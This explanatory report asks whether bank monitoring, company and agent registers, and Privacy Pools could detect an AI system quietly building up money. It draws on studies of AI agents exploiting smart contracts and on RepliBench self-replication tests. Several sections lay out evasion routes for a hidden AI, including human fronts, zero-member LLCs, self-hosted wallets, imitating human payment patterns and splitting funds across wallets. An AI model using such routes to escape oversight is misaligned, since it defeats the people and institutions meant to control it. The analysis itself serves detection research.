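**Theft from smart contracts.** In a 2025 project with Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested whether AI agents could steal from smart contracts. They collected 405 contracts that real attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025, and put each on a private copy of its blockchain. An agent had an hour to find a flaw and write a program to exploit it. To succeed, it had to gain at least 0.1 of the blockchain's own coin. Together, the ten models tested succeeded on 207 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated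 money.

The models might have read about some of these thefts in training, so Xiao and colleagues also looked at contracts that were robbed after the models' training data ended. Three of the models together robbed 19 of these contracts, for up to $4.6 million, but two flaws accounted for 92% of the value. The total is also a poor measure of profit, because the researchers had already picked out contracts with a flaw worth exploiting.

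They therefore ran two models on 2,849 recently created contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694. GPT-5 cost $3,476 to run, which left a profit of $218. The agents also began every test with a million coins, which an escaped AI system would be unlikely to have. But the potential takings had been doubling about every 1.3 months and costs were falling, so the small profit is probably out of date. A real attacker independently exploited one of the two flaws four days after the agent found it. An AI thief would have to compete with such attackers and with owners using AI to repair their contracts.

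Lawful trading has gone badly so far. The accounts in Barton and colleagues' study came from a 21-day contest in February and March 2026, in which 3,505 accounts traded joke tokens with their users' real money. Only 16.2% finished with a profit, and the median account lost about half its value. A 2.3% fee on every trade made it unusually hard to profit.

The same researchers followed a second group of agents from June to August, with ordinary fees and mostly practice money, and the agents still lost. In one comparison, they made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for human amateurs on the same exchange. They typically took positions five times the size of their stake, in both calm and volatile markets. Better models might not have helped much. When Barton and colleagues gave several leading models 416 situations recorded from the trading, they found no statistically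 clear difference in the quality of the decisions. The users' settings and the lists of tokens on display had much more influence on what the agents did, so an agent with better software around it might do better.

AI agents have had mixed results running businesses. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), five AI agents each managed 20 simulated vending machines for 180 simulated days. Four earned less than a simple program that restocked the machines by fixed rules. The agents' ranking also changed when the researchers divided each agent's returns by the cost of running its model, which is the ranking that matters for an agent that pays its own bills.

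Real customers are less predictable than simulated ones. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that when Andon Labs put an AI-run vending machine in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, journalists talked it into giving away snacks and even a PlayStation 5. An AI system that people can talk out of its stock will struggle to accumulate wealth. Andon Labs' later project, Andon Market, was a shop run by an AI called Luna, with a $100,000 budget and a three-year lease. *What happens when AI runs a store*, an early report by Sources, said Luna had spent about $13,000. The Retail Owners Institute, citing other news reports, put revenue at $2,000. New shops often lose money, so these figures are weak evidence, but one founder thought that Luna could do each task separately and lacked "a strategic element".

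All of this evidence comes from agents that people were watching, so an AI system that had made money unnoticed would not appear in it. Wu finds that nobody has good figures for how much agents do on blockchains. Luna's losses and the trading results make large hidden holdings from lawful work seem unlikely at present, but they are much weaker evidence against small holdings, or large ones from theft.

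### What would a detector need to know?

The first step is to establish where the money came from. This would help most if the money was stolen, because victims report thefts and analysts can trace the stolen coins. It would help much less if the money came from gifts, like those to Truth Terminal, or from selling candles.

A detector would also need to know who controls the money. Payment records would show no name if an AI agent used sealed keys, the wrong name if it used a front, and the names of inattentive shareholders if it openly ran a company.

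The total matters because one AI system could divide a fortune among thousands of wallets, each holding a small sum. A detector could also mistake many people's money for the property of a single AI system. The accounts in the trading contest ran on one model and sometimes bought the same token within an hour of each other, but the money belonged to the users.

Finally, the danger depends on what the AI system buys. One that spends $10,000 on computers to run copies of itself may soon be difficult to stop. But plenty of ordinary companies rent computers, so someone monitoring transactions has reason for alarm only if they also know who is behind the purchase.

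Suppose two shops each made $40,000 last year from selling candles, and both paid their taxes. One owner chooses the stock and decides what to do with the profit, while the other handed everything over to an AI system two years ago and has not opened a message from it since. All the money was earned legally, and the two shops' bank statements could be identical.

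## Could transaction monitoring detect an AI system building up money?

If a candle shop run by an AI system has the same bank statements as one run by a person, the bank has no reason to treat them differently. Its software would flag the AI system's shop only if the shop's payments changed. For example, if the shop normally takes in about $15,000 a month, the software might flag a $60,000 payment that arrives from a cryptocurrency exchange and goes out the same afternoon to a company that rents out computers.

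### From an alert to an investigation

The bank's software raises an alert because the sum is unusually large and left the account on the day it arrived. The bank knows how much money moved, which exchange sent it and which company received it. It also has the owner's name on file, but the alert doesn't show who makes the shop's decisions.

An analyst then reads the file and may ask the customer to explain. *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that American regulators confirmed in September 2026 that banks may ask about a payment's purpose or the source of the money, as long as they do not reveal that a suspicious-activity report exists. But the AI system answers the shop's e-mail, so it could reply with a genuine invoice for the computers and a plausible story about the coins. The analyst might learn much more by telephoning the owner.

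Control of a shop can pass to an AI system without any change of owner, so a bank that checked the owner's identity again would find the same person and miss the change. FinCEN, the US agency that receives banks' reports, has also excused banks from verifying a company's owners every time the company opens another account. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) describes a plan to write this into the rules.

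If the analyst is not satisfied, the bank files a report. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025) says this takes about two hours on average and up to 21 in complex cases. According to JD Supra's *Suspicious Activity Reports*, the bank can then rely on its normal monitoring and doesn't have to review separately whether the suspicious activity continues. If the AI system made smaller payments from then on, perhaps nobody would look again.

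The report goes into a database that police and other agencies search. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts more than 63.9 million searches in a year. Investigators who have credible evidence of money laundering or terrorism can also ask financial firms across the country whether a suspect has accounts with them. That year they made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses. This is a good way to find out how much one suspect holds, but investigators need a name to start with, and an AI system using 20 unconnected fronts would look like 20 separate customers.

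Investigators can also trace the coins back along the public ledger. Analysts use software to group addresses that probably have the same owner, for example because they jointly funded one payment. They can then add up holdings that no single bank would see. In the Gratkowski case, discussed on a podcast by the American digital-rights group EFF, investigators asked an exchange who was behind an address and got a name. A federal appeals court held that they did not need a warrant.

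| Stage | Where the money came from | Who controls it | Total held | What it is spent on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank alert | The last sender | The name on the account | The balance at that bank | The direct recipient |
| Analyst's review | The customer's explanation and papers | The name on the account, unless the analyst reaches the owner | Accounts at that bank | Invoices, if the customer supplies them |
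| Blockchain tracing | Earlier addresses, often as far back as a mixer | A name, if some firm has one | Addresses the analyst can link | The recipient's address |
| Criminal investigation | Records from every firm involved | Possibly the truth, from interviews and seized computers | Accounts under every known name | The supplier's own records |

Control is the hardest of the four facts to establish, and only the investigation has much chance of doing so. But investigators need a reason to start, and an AI system that earned its money legally and bought ordinary computing power may not have given them one.

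### Payments that never meet a regulated firm

Transaction monitoring can detect this money only if it passes through a firm that has a duty to monitor it. A US FinCEN proposal in the Federal Register (2026) lists 11 kinds of financial institution with such duties. They include banks, casinos, insurers, dealers in precious metals, and money services businesses, a category that covers cryptocurrency exchanges. Companies that rent out computers are not on the list, although computers may be the most important thing an AI system pays for.

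For cryptocurrency, the boundary comes largely from guidance FinCEN issued in 2013. As Allen and colleagues recount, it classed only exchangers and administrators as money transmitters, so someone who mines coins and spends them is a user. In 2019 FinCEN applied the same approach to newer services. A mixing service that accepts customers' coins and sends them on is a money transmitter, but a programmer who only publishes mixing software is not, and neither is a person who uses a self-hosted wallet to buy things.

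Software agents can already buy things in the same way. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe x402, a protocol that the exchange Coinbase started. An agent asks a server for data, and the server replies with a price and payment instructions. The agent pays from its wallet and asks again. If both sides use self-hosted wallets, neither has to check the other's identity or report the payment.

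The ledger still shows an x402 payment, but other protocols record less on the blockchain. With the Machine Payments Protocol, which the payments company Stripe developed with the blockchain Tempo, an agent can lock up money once and then send signed vouchers off the blockchain as it uses a service. An outside analyst would see the deposit and the final settlement, but not each purchase, even though nobody had used a mixer. The amounts are probably small so far. Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited figure of just over $3 million for payments between agents on one platform.

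In November 2026, the American regulator FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old proposal to collect identifying information on much smaller international payments and to cover cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. But Congress passed a law in 2025 that treats issuers of stablecoins, the dollar-backed tokens agents mostly use, as financial institutions and requires them to run anti-money-laundering programmes. Even so, an issuer may have no customer relationship with somebody who received its tokens from a stranger.

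An AI system could probably hold a modest fortune without dealing with a regulated firm. It would have more trouble buying from sellers who want dollars paid into a bank account or proof of identity.

### Identity checks as an obstacle

The best evidence that identity checks hold AI systems back comes from RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that the UK government's AI Security Institute introduced in 2025 to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet without help. The model would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), get hold of computers, install itself on them and keep running there. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud company and passing the checks that financial services require. Identity checks were among the steps that stopped the first models the institute tested.

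Models have improved greatly on the tests as a whole. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

The detailed results give less reason to rely on identity checks, because the strongest models did best at getting money and computers, where those checks apply, and worst at installing themselves and staying there. But these scores are averages over several tasks, so a model could do well by renting computers while failing to open a bank account. The institute also used simplified versions of the tasks. It thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had seen no evidence of any trying to replicate spontaneously.

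Allen and colleagues more recently described identity checks as an obstacle, but they relied on a survey of the field rather than a new test. Models have become far more capable since the summer of 2025, so the 60% figure is probably too low for today's best models. Criminals have also been using AI against banks for some time. In November 2024, FinCEN issued an alert about fraud schemes that used deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video of people).

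An AI system could also get round the check by hiring a person as a front, but that person may get nervous, ask for more money or talk to the police. Identity checks may therefore be more useful for forcing an AI system to involve people than for recognising it as an AI.

### How much do the controls catch?

Governments built these controls to find criminals, and the results have been poor for the money spent. Axelsen and colleagues put worldwide spending on financial crime compliance at more than $200 billion in 2023, compared with an estimated $3.1 trillion in illicit flows. They cite a 2020 paper by Ronald Pol for the estimate that authorities seize less than 1% of criminal money. In 2011, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime had suggested that the share was about 0.2%.

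Such estimates divide a roughly known sum by one that is mostly guesswork. They also leave out crimes that people did not commit because they saw no way to hide the money, and cases where investigators caught the criminal but did not recover the money. If deterrence were strong, however, laundering should be expensive, and Axelsen and colleagues report that it costs criminals only about 3%. They also cite recent work by Nazzari and Reuter, who found little evidence that the spending had made laundering harder and thought the system mainly produced intelligence.

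Someone looking for AI wealth would want intelligence, so the seizure rate matters less than how often a report alerts investigators to someone they did not already suspect. The newest American figures, from the 2025 fiscal year, are a partial measure of this. Financial firms and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports and 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. Of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal branch opened that year, 11.7% originated from one of these filings, but 88.6% had a main subject that appeared in at least one.

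The gap between those percentages suggests that investigators use the database mostly to learn about people they have already found some other way. That use would be little help in finding an AI system nobody suspects. Still, roughly one case in nine is not trivial, and some of these criminals might otherwise have escaped notice.

FinCEN does not publish a false-alarm rate, and calculating one would be hard because a report that leads nowhere may still be about a criminal. Many reports may also go unread. Danish firms filed over 80,000 in 2023, and Axelsen and colleagues say that fewer than half received any follow-up.

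Monitoring works much better when a victim complains. Under a FinCEN programme for recovering money stolen online, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in 2025, and the agency's partners froze half of it. FinCEN has also had some success with crimes whose patterns it already knows. Morrison Foerster notes that the agency linked $12.7 billion of suspicious activity to cryptocurrency investment scams by analysing 33,904 reports. Such methods might well catch an AI system that stole its money, but investigators have no collection of known cases to teach them what a law-abiding system's payments look like.

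### A million alerts for 900 accounts

Even a very good detector would wrongly flag far more accounts than it correctly flagged, because AI-controlled accounts are presumably rare. Suppose AI systems secretly control 1,000 of a country's 100 million accounts, and a detector flags 90% of those and only 1% of the others. It would flag 900 AI-controlled accounts and about 1 million others. No bank is known to have a detector this accurate.

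The detector finds 900 of the 1,000 accounts. It also flags 1% of the remaining 99,999,000, which is 999,990 accounts belonging to ordinary customers. The chance that a flagged account is really AI-controlled is

P = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of accounts that AI systems control, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Here P is about 0.09%, or one in 1,112. To make half the alerts correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 111,000.

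A rich country could afford to have analysts review a million alerts. At ten minutes each, the work would take about 170,000 hours, or a year for fewer than 100 people. The number of alerts therefore doesn't prove that mass screening cannot work, although people sometimes assume it does. But an analyst who spent ten minutes with a candle shop's bank statement would not learn who was running the shop.

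A second test would help greatly if it made different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would leave 810 AI-controlled accounts among roughly 10,000 innocent ones. A third such test would leave 729 among about 100. But another program reading the same payments would probably make many of the same mistakes. Independent evidence would have to come from another source, such as a conversation with the owner or a record of which computer sent the instructions. Collecting that from a million people would be far more intrusive than screening their payments.

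### When everyone has an agent

The obvious sign to look for is behaviour that seems mechanical, such as payments at four in the morning, responses within a second and hundreds of tiny purchases. A few years ago, an analyst who saw this in a personal account would have had good reason to look into it.

Millions of people now have personal agents, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, that can buy things for them. Mao and colleagues distinguish agents that need a human to confirm each payment from those that act within limits set by their user and face only occasional review. The second kind might reorder printer ink while its user is asleep. The money still isn't AI wealth, because the user chose the limits and can change them.

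This ordinary use could greatly increase the false alerts from the detector in the example. Suppose 10 million of the 100 million customers let agents pay for them, and the detector wrongly flags half of those customers because their payments look mechanical. False alerts would rise from about one million to nearly six million, and only about one alert in 6,600 would be correct. The bank could make the detector less sensitive to mechanical behaviour, but it would miss more of the accounts it was looking for.

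The change began before these products appeared. The AI Security Institute examined over 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI systems to financial services and found that, between December 2024 and July 2025, new tools increasingly let AI systems carry out transactions instead of just reading data.

Some developers want agents to identify themselves. A draft Ethereum standard, ERC-8004, would let smart contracts distinguish payments started by agents from those started by people, and apply different limits to them. This might reduce fraud, but it would not distinguish an agent with an attentive user from one whose user has died. An AI system trying to stay hidden could also leave off the label and imitate the timing and pattern of a person's payments.

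### Would AI monitors do better?

AI can also monitor transactions. Axelsen and colleagues spent eight weeks building a prototype with a Danish company that was applying for a cryptocurrency licence. Fixed rules scored the transactions for risk, and AI agents then investigated alerts and drafted reports. The team tried it on 816,227 trades of game-related digital collectibles, which produced 3,055,724 alerts. Alerts outnumbered trades because each trade had a buyer and a seller and could break several rules.

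In one case, the prototype flagged a new wallet that had repeatedly traded back and forth with another for about $60 to $65 a time, below the threshold for identity checks. Its explanation was possible market manipulation by somebody faking demand. Software can do this useful work at any hour for far less than an analyst costs. But a new wallet making repetitive small trades might belong to a fraudster, a keen player or an AI agent, and the prototype's explanation did not address who or what held the keys.

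More training would not easily fix this. Allen and colleagues find that AI analysis of blockchain payments works best in controlled settings with plenty of training examples. Banks have many examples of stolen cards but hardly any confirmed examples of AI wealth. They could create some by giving money to test agents and watching how the agents spend it, but a detector trained on these agents might miss a system that was trying to hide.

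AI monitors might make more progress in estimating the total that one controller holds. They could compare millions of accounts for shared timing, suppliers or wording in payment messages, and link shops that seem unrelated. But as in the joke-token contest, accounts that behave alike may belong to different people. Finding such links across banks would also require somebody to combine the banks' records. American banks are already allowed to share information about suspected laundering, but only about 65,000 of the 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in 2025 mentioned such sharing.

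Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *CyberAId*, propose a more private arrangement where banks' AI agents would share detection rules and lessons from past cases, but not customers' data. They plan to test it on money laundering at payment companies. It could help a small bank recognise a trick that a large one had already seen, but neither bank would learn that the same AI system had an account at both, because that would require sharing customer data.

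When Congress reformed the law in 2021, it complained that the system still relied on individual reports and assumed decades-old technology. Regulators have since proposed that banks put more of their effort into higher-risk customers, though the proposals were still pending in October 2026. This seems sensible for detecting drug money, but banks would give less attention to small shops that pay their taxes, including any run by an AI system.

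Cheap AI analysts could make up for some of that by reading every account closely. The lawyer Marta Belcher, EFF's guest on the podcast, already objects that American banks hand over records without a warrant, even for people nobody suspects. She cites protesters in Hong Kong who queued to buy metro tickets with cash so that electronic payments would not place them at a demonstration. Human analysts currently have no time to examine most unusual purchases, but an AI monitor could examine them all. It would be much better at identifying who had gone to a protest than at telling whether a shopkeeper or an AI system was running a shop.

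## Would registers of companies and AI agents show who controls the money?

A government can require a shop to report who runs it, rather than guess from its payments. Many countries do this through registers of beneficial owners, and several groups have proposed or built similar registers for AI agents. A register can name the person who is supposed to be in control, which payment records often don't, but the name is useful only if that person really is in control.

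### What companies file

In the European Union, a company files at least the name, month and year of birth, nationality and country of residence of each beneficial owner, along with the size and nature of the owner's stake. A person usually counts as a beneficial owner if they hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, or control the company in another way, such as through a right to appoint most of the directors. A company that cannot find such a person names its senior managers instead. EU law defines a beneficial owner as a human being, so a company could not list an AI system as one.

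The candle shop whose owner handed control to an AI system two years ago could fill in this form truthfully, since the owner still holds all the shares. A register might expose a company that lied about its shareholders, but it would not show that an AI system controls this shop's money.

Registers also differ in how carefully anyone checks them. For years Britain's Companies House published more or less what companies sent it, and it didn't require directors and major owners to prove their identity until November 2025. A 2024 EU directive lets registrars inspect a company's premises. American banks compile their own ownership records when a company opens an account. They have to verify that the named people exist, but they can normally take the customer's word that these people own the company.

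### Who may look

Under a 2018 directive, anyone could consult the EU's ownership registers. A Luxembourg company and a businessman challenged this, and the businessman said that publication exposed him and his family to kidnapping and extortion. In November 2022 the EU Court of Justice struck down the general right of access. The court accepted that fighting money laundering could justify serious intrusions into privacy, but found that this one went further than strictly necessary. Anyone could look up an owner's investments for any reason, then keep the data and pass it on.

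Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public within days. Under the 2024 directive, authorities have access, as do banks checking their customers, but journalists, campaigners and researchers must show a legitimate interest connected with money laundering or related crimes. Member states had until July 2026 to adopt the access rules. A researcher looking for companies run by AI systems might struggle to qualify, because a company that earns its money honestly and pays its taxes isn't laundering money.

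The United States never opened its register to the public and has now abandoned most of it. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 so that investigators could trace shell companies, which exist on paper but do little or no business. FinCEN exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. It also announced that it would delete what US persons had already reported. Foreign companies that register to do business in the country must still report their foreign owners.

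Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the old rule a "burdensome reporting requirement for millions of law-abiding business owners" (Bramwell, *FinCEN Permanently Nixes Beneficial Ownership Reporting*, 2026). Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October. According to The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026), they argue that the exemption repeals the act by regulation, because it covers more than 99.9% of the companies that originally had to report. The Treasury replies that the act allows it to exempt whole classes of companies. The states also want the court to stop the deletion, which they say FinCEN plans to complete by February 2027. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says it is unclear whether FinCEN has already started.

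Whoever is right about the law, the federal register is currently almost useless for finding AI wealth, because anyone can form an American company for an AI system quickly and cheaply without having to report anything to the register.

### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued that a company could continue to exist with no human members. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) describes his method. A person forms a limited liability company (LLC) as its only member and writes an operating agreement, the company's internal rulebook, under which the company does whatever a particular program decides. The person then transfers some assets to the company and resigns.

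Bayern thinks American law might let this company continue indefinitely. The law would still not recognise the program as a person, but it does recognise the company, which can own property, sign contracts and sue. The program would be able to use all these powers.

One objection is that the model law on which many states base their rules dissolves an LLC that has had no members for 90 days in a row. Bayern answers that the operating agreement can override this rule. He also suggests forming two companies, each the sole member of the other, so that each always has a member. Matthew Scherer rejected Bayern's reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). A judge could also reasonably point out that legislators wrote these laws for businesses that people own. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), thought Bayern was right about the law but found the result alarming. He expected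 criminals to use such companies and doubted that states competing for incorporation fees would stop them.

No court seems to have settled the matter, but what a company like this would file is fairly clear. In Delaware, a new LLC gives its name and the address of a registered agent, a local representative who accepts legal papers. It doesn't list its members, so the state wouldn't know when the last one left. The company wouldn't have to report to the federal register either.

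The company would have difficulty opening a bank account. American banks must record one individual with significant responsibility for managing the company, even if nobody owns a quarter of it. Elsewhere the difficulty would come sooner, because two European companies that owned each other would have to name their senior managers, and Britain requires every company to have at least one human director.

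An AI system would therefore need a human front for many ordinary purposes, or have to keep its money in a self-hosted wallet, which requires no company. A memberless company seems to offer an AI system little that a company with an inattentive owner doesn't, and it carries more legal risk.

### Know your agent

Another approach is to register the software, as Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, would have its own identifier. Anyone dealing with that instance could look up, for example, whether it had a safety certificate or whom to contact to shut it down. Chan and colleagues thought identifiers most worthwhile where AI systems make payments or contact people. The scheme relies heavily on deployers, the people or companies that put a system to use. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home is their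 own deployer and can leave the identifier off.

"Know your agent" schemes apply the idea to finance, with a name adapted from "know your customer". Mao and colleagues ask who the customer is when an agent controls a wallet. It might be the person who deployed the agent, the company that made the model or the developer of the software around it. They propose a model with three tiers:

- The deployer proves their legal identity before launching the agent, and ties it to the agent's identifier.
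- The infrastructure operator, such as a platform that provides wallets for agents, monitors payments and reports suspicious ones.
- The agent is an automated process and has no regulatory duties of its own.

This sensibly puts the duties on people and firms that a court can reach. But a deployer who runs an agent on their own computer, with a self-hosted wallet, may not need an operator, in which case nobody does the monitoring. The record of who deployed the agent can also go out of date. If the deployer dies, it will still correctly name the person who launched the agent, but that person will no longer direct it.

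Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, proposes that a firm should make five checks and keep making them, because agents change their models and tools:

- **Identity:** who operates the agent, and which legal person stands behind it.
- **Capability:** what the agent can technically do, and with which model and tools.
- **Authority:** what the agent may do, including its spending limits and approved trading partners.
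- **Provenance:** which instruction, data and software led to a particular action.
- **Recourse:** who can pause the agent, dispute a payment or put things right.

Gong distinguishes capability from authority, since an agent that can sign a payment may not have permission to do so. For AI wealth, provenance and recourse matter more. If a firm could trace payments to recent human instructions, it would have real evidence that somebody was directing the agent. But an AI system with access to its owner's e-mail could write those instructions itself. The firm would do better to test recourse by asking the listed person to pause the agent, which the owner of the neglected candle shop might not know how to do.

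Gong assumes that a person or institution always remains legally responsible for the agent, so his proposal does not cover agents for which no one is responsible. His checks are meant to keep an agent within its instructions, and they would work best inside a regulated firm that had approved every agent itself.

### A register that anyone can join

ERC-8004, the draft Ethereum standard, takes the opposite approach, because no authority decides who may register. The system that Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* is a set of three registries, although Mao and colleagues describe the standard as a way to set spending limits for agents. The identity registry gives each agent a token and a link to a file describing its services. The reputation registry holds scores from customers. The validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of agents'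 work, but it was not running by mid-May 2026.

The standard went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and soon spread to other blockchains. By May, people had registered more than 170,000 agents on the three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues examined, but most of the entries were placeholders. Roughly 12,000 agents had a valid file and at least one live service (3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base). On Ethereum, 1% of the wallets held 58.5% of the agents. Ownership may be even more concentrated than that, since one person can have many wallets.

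The reputation scores are less reliable. Xiong and colleagues found signs that 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum and 90.6% on Base were coordinated accounts, probably run by people posing as many customers. Faking a review typically cost less than six cents, and an AI system could fake good reviews of itself.

The standard does require some proof of control over keys. For example, an agent's owner can list a new payment wallet for it only with a signature from that wallet, so whoever holds the wallet's key must have agreed. But control of a key can be transferred, as Alqithami (2026) points out in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*. If a developer gave an AI system the only copy of a key, the entry would look the same. The agent's token can also be transferred, and the ledger would show the transfer but not whether the new holder was a person.

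All of these records leave something to trust:

| Record | What a check can establish | What readers must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership register | The named owners are real people | They are the only owners, and they direct the company |
| American bank's ownership record | The named people are real | They own or manage the company |
| Agent identifier (Chan and colleagues) | Which deployer issued it, if the deployer signs it | The deployer's description of the system |
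| Three-tier model (Mao and colleagues) | Who launched the agent | The same person still directs it |
| Five checks (Gong) | The agent's spending limits, payments and logs | A human wrote the instructions |
| ERC-8004 entry (Xiong and colleagues) | Which key holds the agent's token | The agent's services, and its claimed identities on other blockchains |

### Fronts and refusals

An AI system trying to stay hidden would have no reason to register as an agent. If it needed an entry in the register, it could pay someone to be its deployer. That person would pass the identity check under the three-tier model, and the operator would monitor the payments without knowing that the deployer took orders from the agent.

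Registration would still make fronts riskier to use. Someone who signs a false statement about who directs an agent could be prosecuted for it, even if the agent had done no harm. A government could also require deployers to renew their registration in person each year. This would reveal deployers who had died and might prompt neglectful ones to check their accounts, though a well-paid front would presumably turn up. Every honest deployer would also have to spend a morning renewing.

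Supporters of registration can reply that nobody needs to find unregistered agents, because businesses can refuse to serve them. This works when the customer is obviously an agent, but an unregistered agent can claim to be a person. If a cloud company accepted any human with an e-mail address, the agent would sign up as a human. The company would have to ask everyone who signed up as a person to prove it, perhaps with a personhood credential, which shows that its holder is a real and distinct person without revealing who they are.

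Refusal also has to be nearly universal. Suppose 95% of the firms that rent out computers refuse unregistered agents, and an AI system tries 50 firms at random. If the firms decide independently, there is about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) that all 50 refuse, and a 92% chance that at least one accepts. That firm might be small, expensive or unreliable, so the refusals would still slow the AI system down. They would matter more if the system needed thousands of advanced chips, which few firms can supply, but registering the hardware might then be simpler.

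### What registration exposes

Registers mainly burden people who obey the rules. The EU case was about strangers looking up owners' investments, but restricting access does not remove the risk, because officials can find new uses for the data. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed changes to what American banks ask about a company's owners. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) explains that banks could no longer accept the taxpayer numbers of people who have no Social Security number. The proposal also confirms that banks may ask about immigration status when other risk factors justify it. WilmerHale warns that Congress, the states or a later administration may want to know whether banks helped immigration enforcement. The changes would make owners reveal more without helping banks learn whether an AI system ran the business.

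Registers of agents could expose even more. Xiong and colleagues used the payment wallets listed under ERC-8004 to match payments to particular agents, and anyone can do the same with a public ledger. If an entry also named the agent's user, strangers could connect those payments with a person. Gong would keep most of the evidence private, but firms would have to be able to reconstruct it, and auditors or supervisors could see it where necessary. For a personal agent, this evidence might include the user's instructions. If the agent placed an order with a pharmacy, its log might show the symptoms the user had described as well as the payment a bank could see.

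If governments registered only AI agents, people who make their own payments would keep their privacy, as long as sellers did not start asking all customers to prove that they were human. The millions of people who now have personal agents would be protected much less, because records of an agent's purchases reveal much of its user's life.

A narrower rule might cover only agents that hold their own keys or spend more than a certain amount each month. Most people's shopping agents would then be exempt. But an AI system could stay under the spending limit by dividing its purchases among hundreds of agents.

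## What do Privacy Pools prove, and would they expose AI wealth?

Privacy Pools grew out of problems with Tornado Cash, an Ethereum mixer that accepts coins from anyone. People who withdraw from Tornado Cash prove only that they made one of the earlier deposits, so a nurse hiding her savings from her neighbours looks the same as a hacker hiding stolen money.

Tornado Cash has a compliance tool that shows exactly which deposit a withdrawal came from, but Buterin, Illum and colleagues (2024) note in *Blockchain privacy and regulatory compliance* that it saw little use. To show an exchange that she wasn't the hacker, the nurse would have to trust it with the link between her deposit and her withdrawal, which she had used the mixer to hide.

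### The Tornado Cash cases

In August 2022 the US Treasury put the smart contracts of the mixer Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, after evidence that North Korean hackers had used them. *How Attackers Launder Funds through Mixers* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces $449 million of deposits to a single theft that year, from the Ronin network. The sanctions effectively barred Americans from using the contracts for any purpose, even legitimate ones. *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility* (Huseynov, Shahzaib and colleagues, 2026) reports that use fell sharply and that parts of the Ethereum network began to refuse or avoid payments connected with the mixer.

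A group of users sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in November 2024. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which foreigners have an interest. The court held that a smart contract isn't property under that law if nobody can alter it or has its administrative keys, according to Basis Desk's *Smart Contracts, Privacy Tools and Sanctions Law Explained* (2026). The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list in March 2025.

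The ruling did not protect the people who wrote the software. Prosecutors charged two of them, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, in 2023. On 6 August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but deadlocked on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions (Mayer Brown, *The Tornado Cash Trials Mixed Verdict Implications for Developer Liability*, 2025). FinCEN's guidance exempts programmers who only publish mixing software, but prosecutors argued that Storm had helped run a business.

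In March 2026, prosecutors asked to retry Roman Storm on the two undecided charges. Less than a week earlier, the Treasury had acknowledged that mixers can serve "legitimate financial privacy purposes", according to DL News' *Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm faces retrial*. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reported that the judge, who moved the retrial to 26 April 2027 in August, had not yet ruled on Storm's request for an acquittal.

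The Tornado Cash software still works. Barrington (2026) reported in November, in *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash*, that the thief had waited two months and then begun sending tens of millions of dollars through the mixer.

### How the proof works

Buterin and Soleimani wrote the Privacy Pools paper with Nadler, Schär and Jacob Illum of Chainalysis, a company that analyses blockchain payments. Soleimani develops Privacy Pools, and Chainalysis sells the kind of screening the protocol needs, so both have a commercial interest in it. The mathematics doesn't depend on their motives, and most of it comes from older systems such as Zcash and Tornado Cash.

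A coin in such a system starts with a secret s, a long random number that only its owner knows. The owner's software puts it through a hash function, which turns any input into a string of fixed length that looks random and that nobody can feasibly turn back into the input. This gives two values:

L = hash(s + 1)

U = hash(s + 2)

L is the coin ID, which the owner publishes when depositing. U is the nullifier, the mixer's one-time code, which the owner publishes when withdrawing. The contract rejects any nullifier that has already been used. An observer who has every coin ID and every nullifier still can't match them without the secrets.

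The contract stores the coin IDs in a Merkle tree. It hashes each neighbouring pair of IDs together, then each pair of results, until only one value, the root, remains. Changing any ID would change the root. To show that an ID is in the tree, its owner needs only the neighbouring value at each level, or about 13 values for 8,000 deposits.

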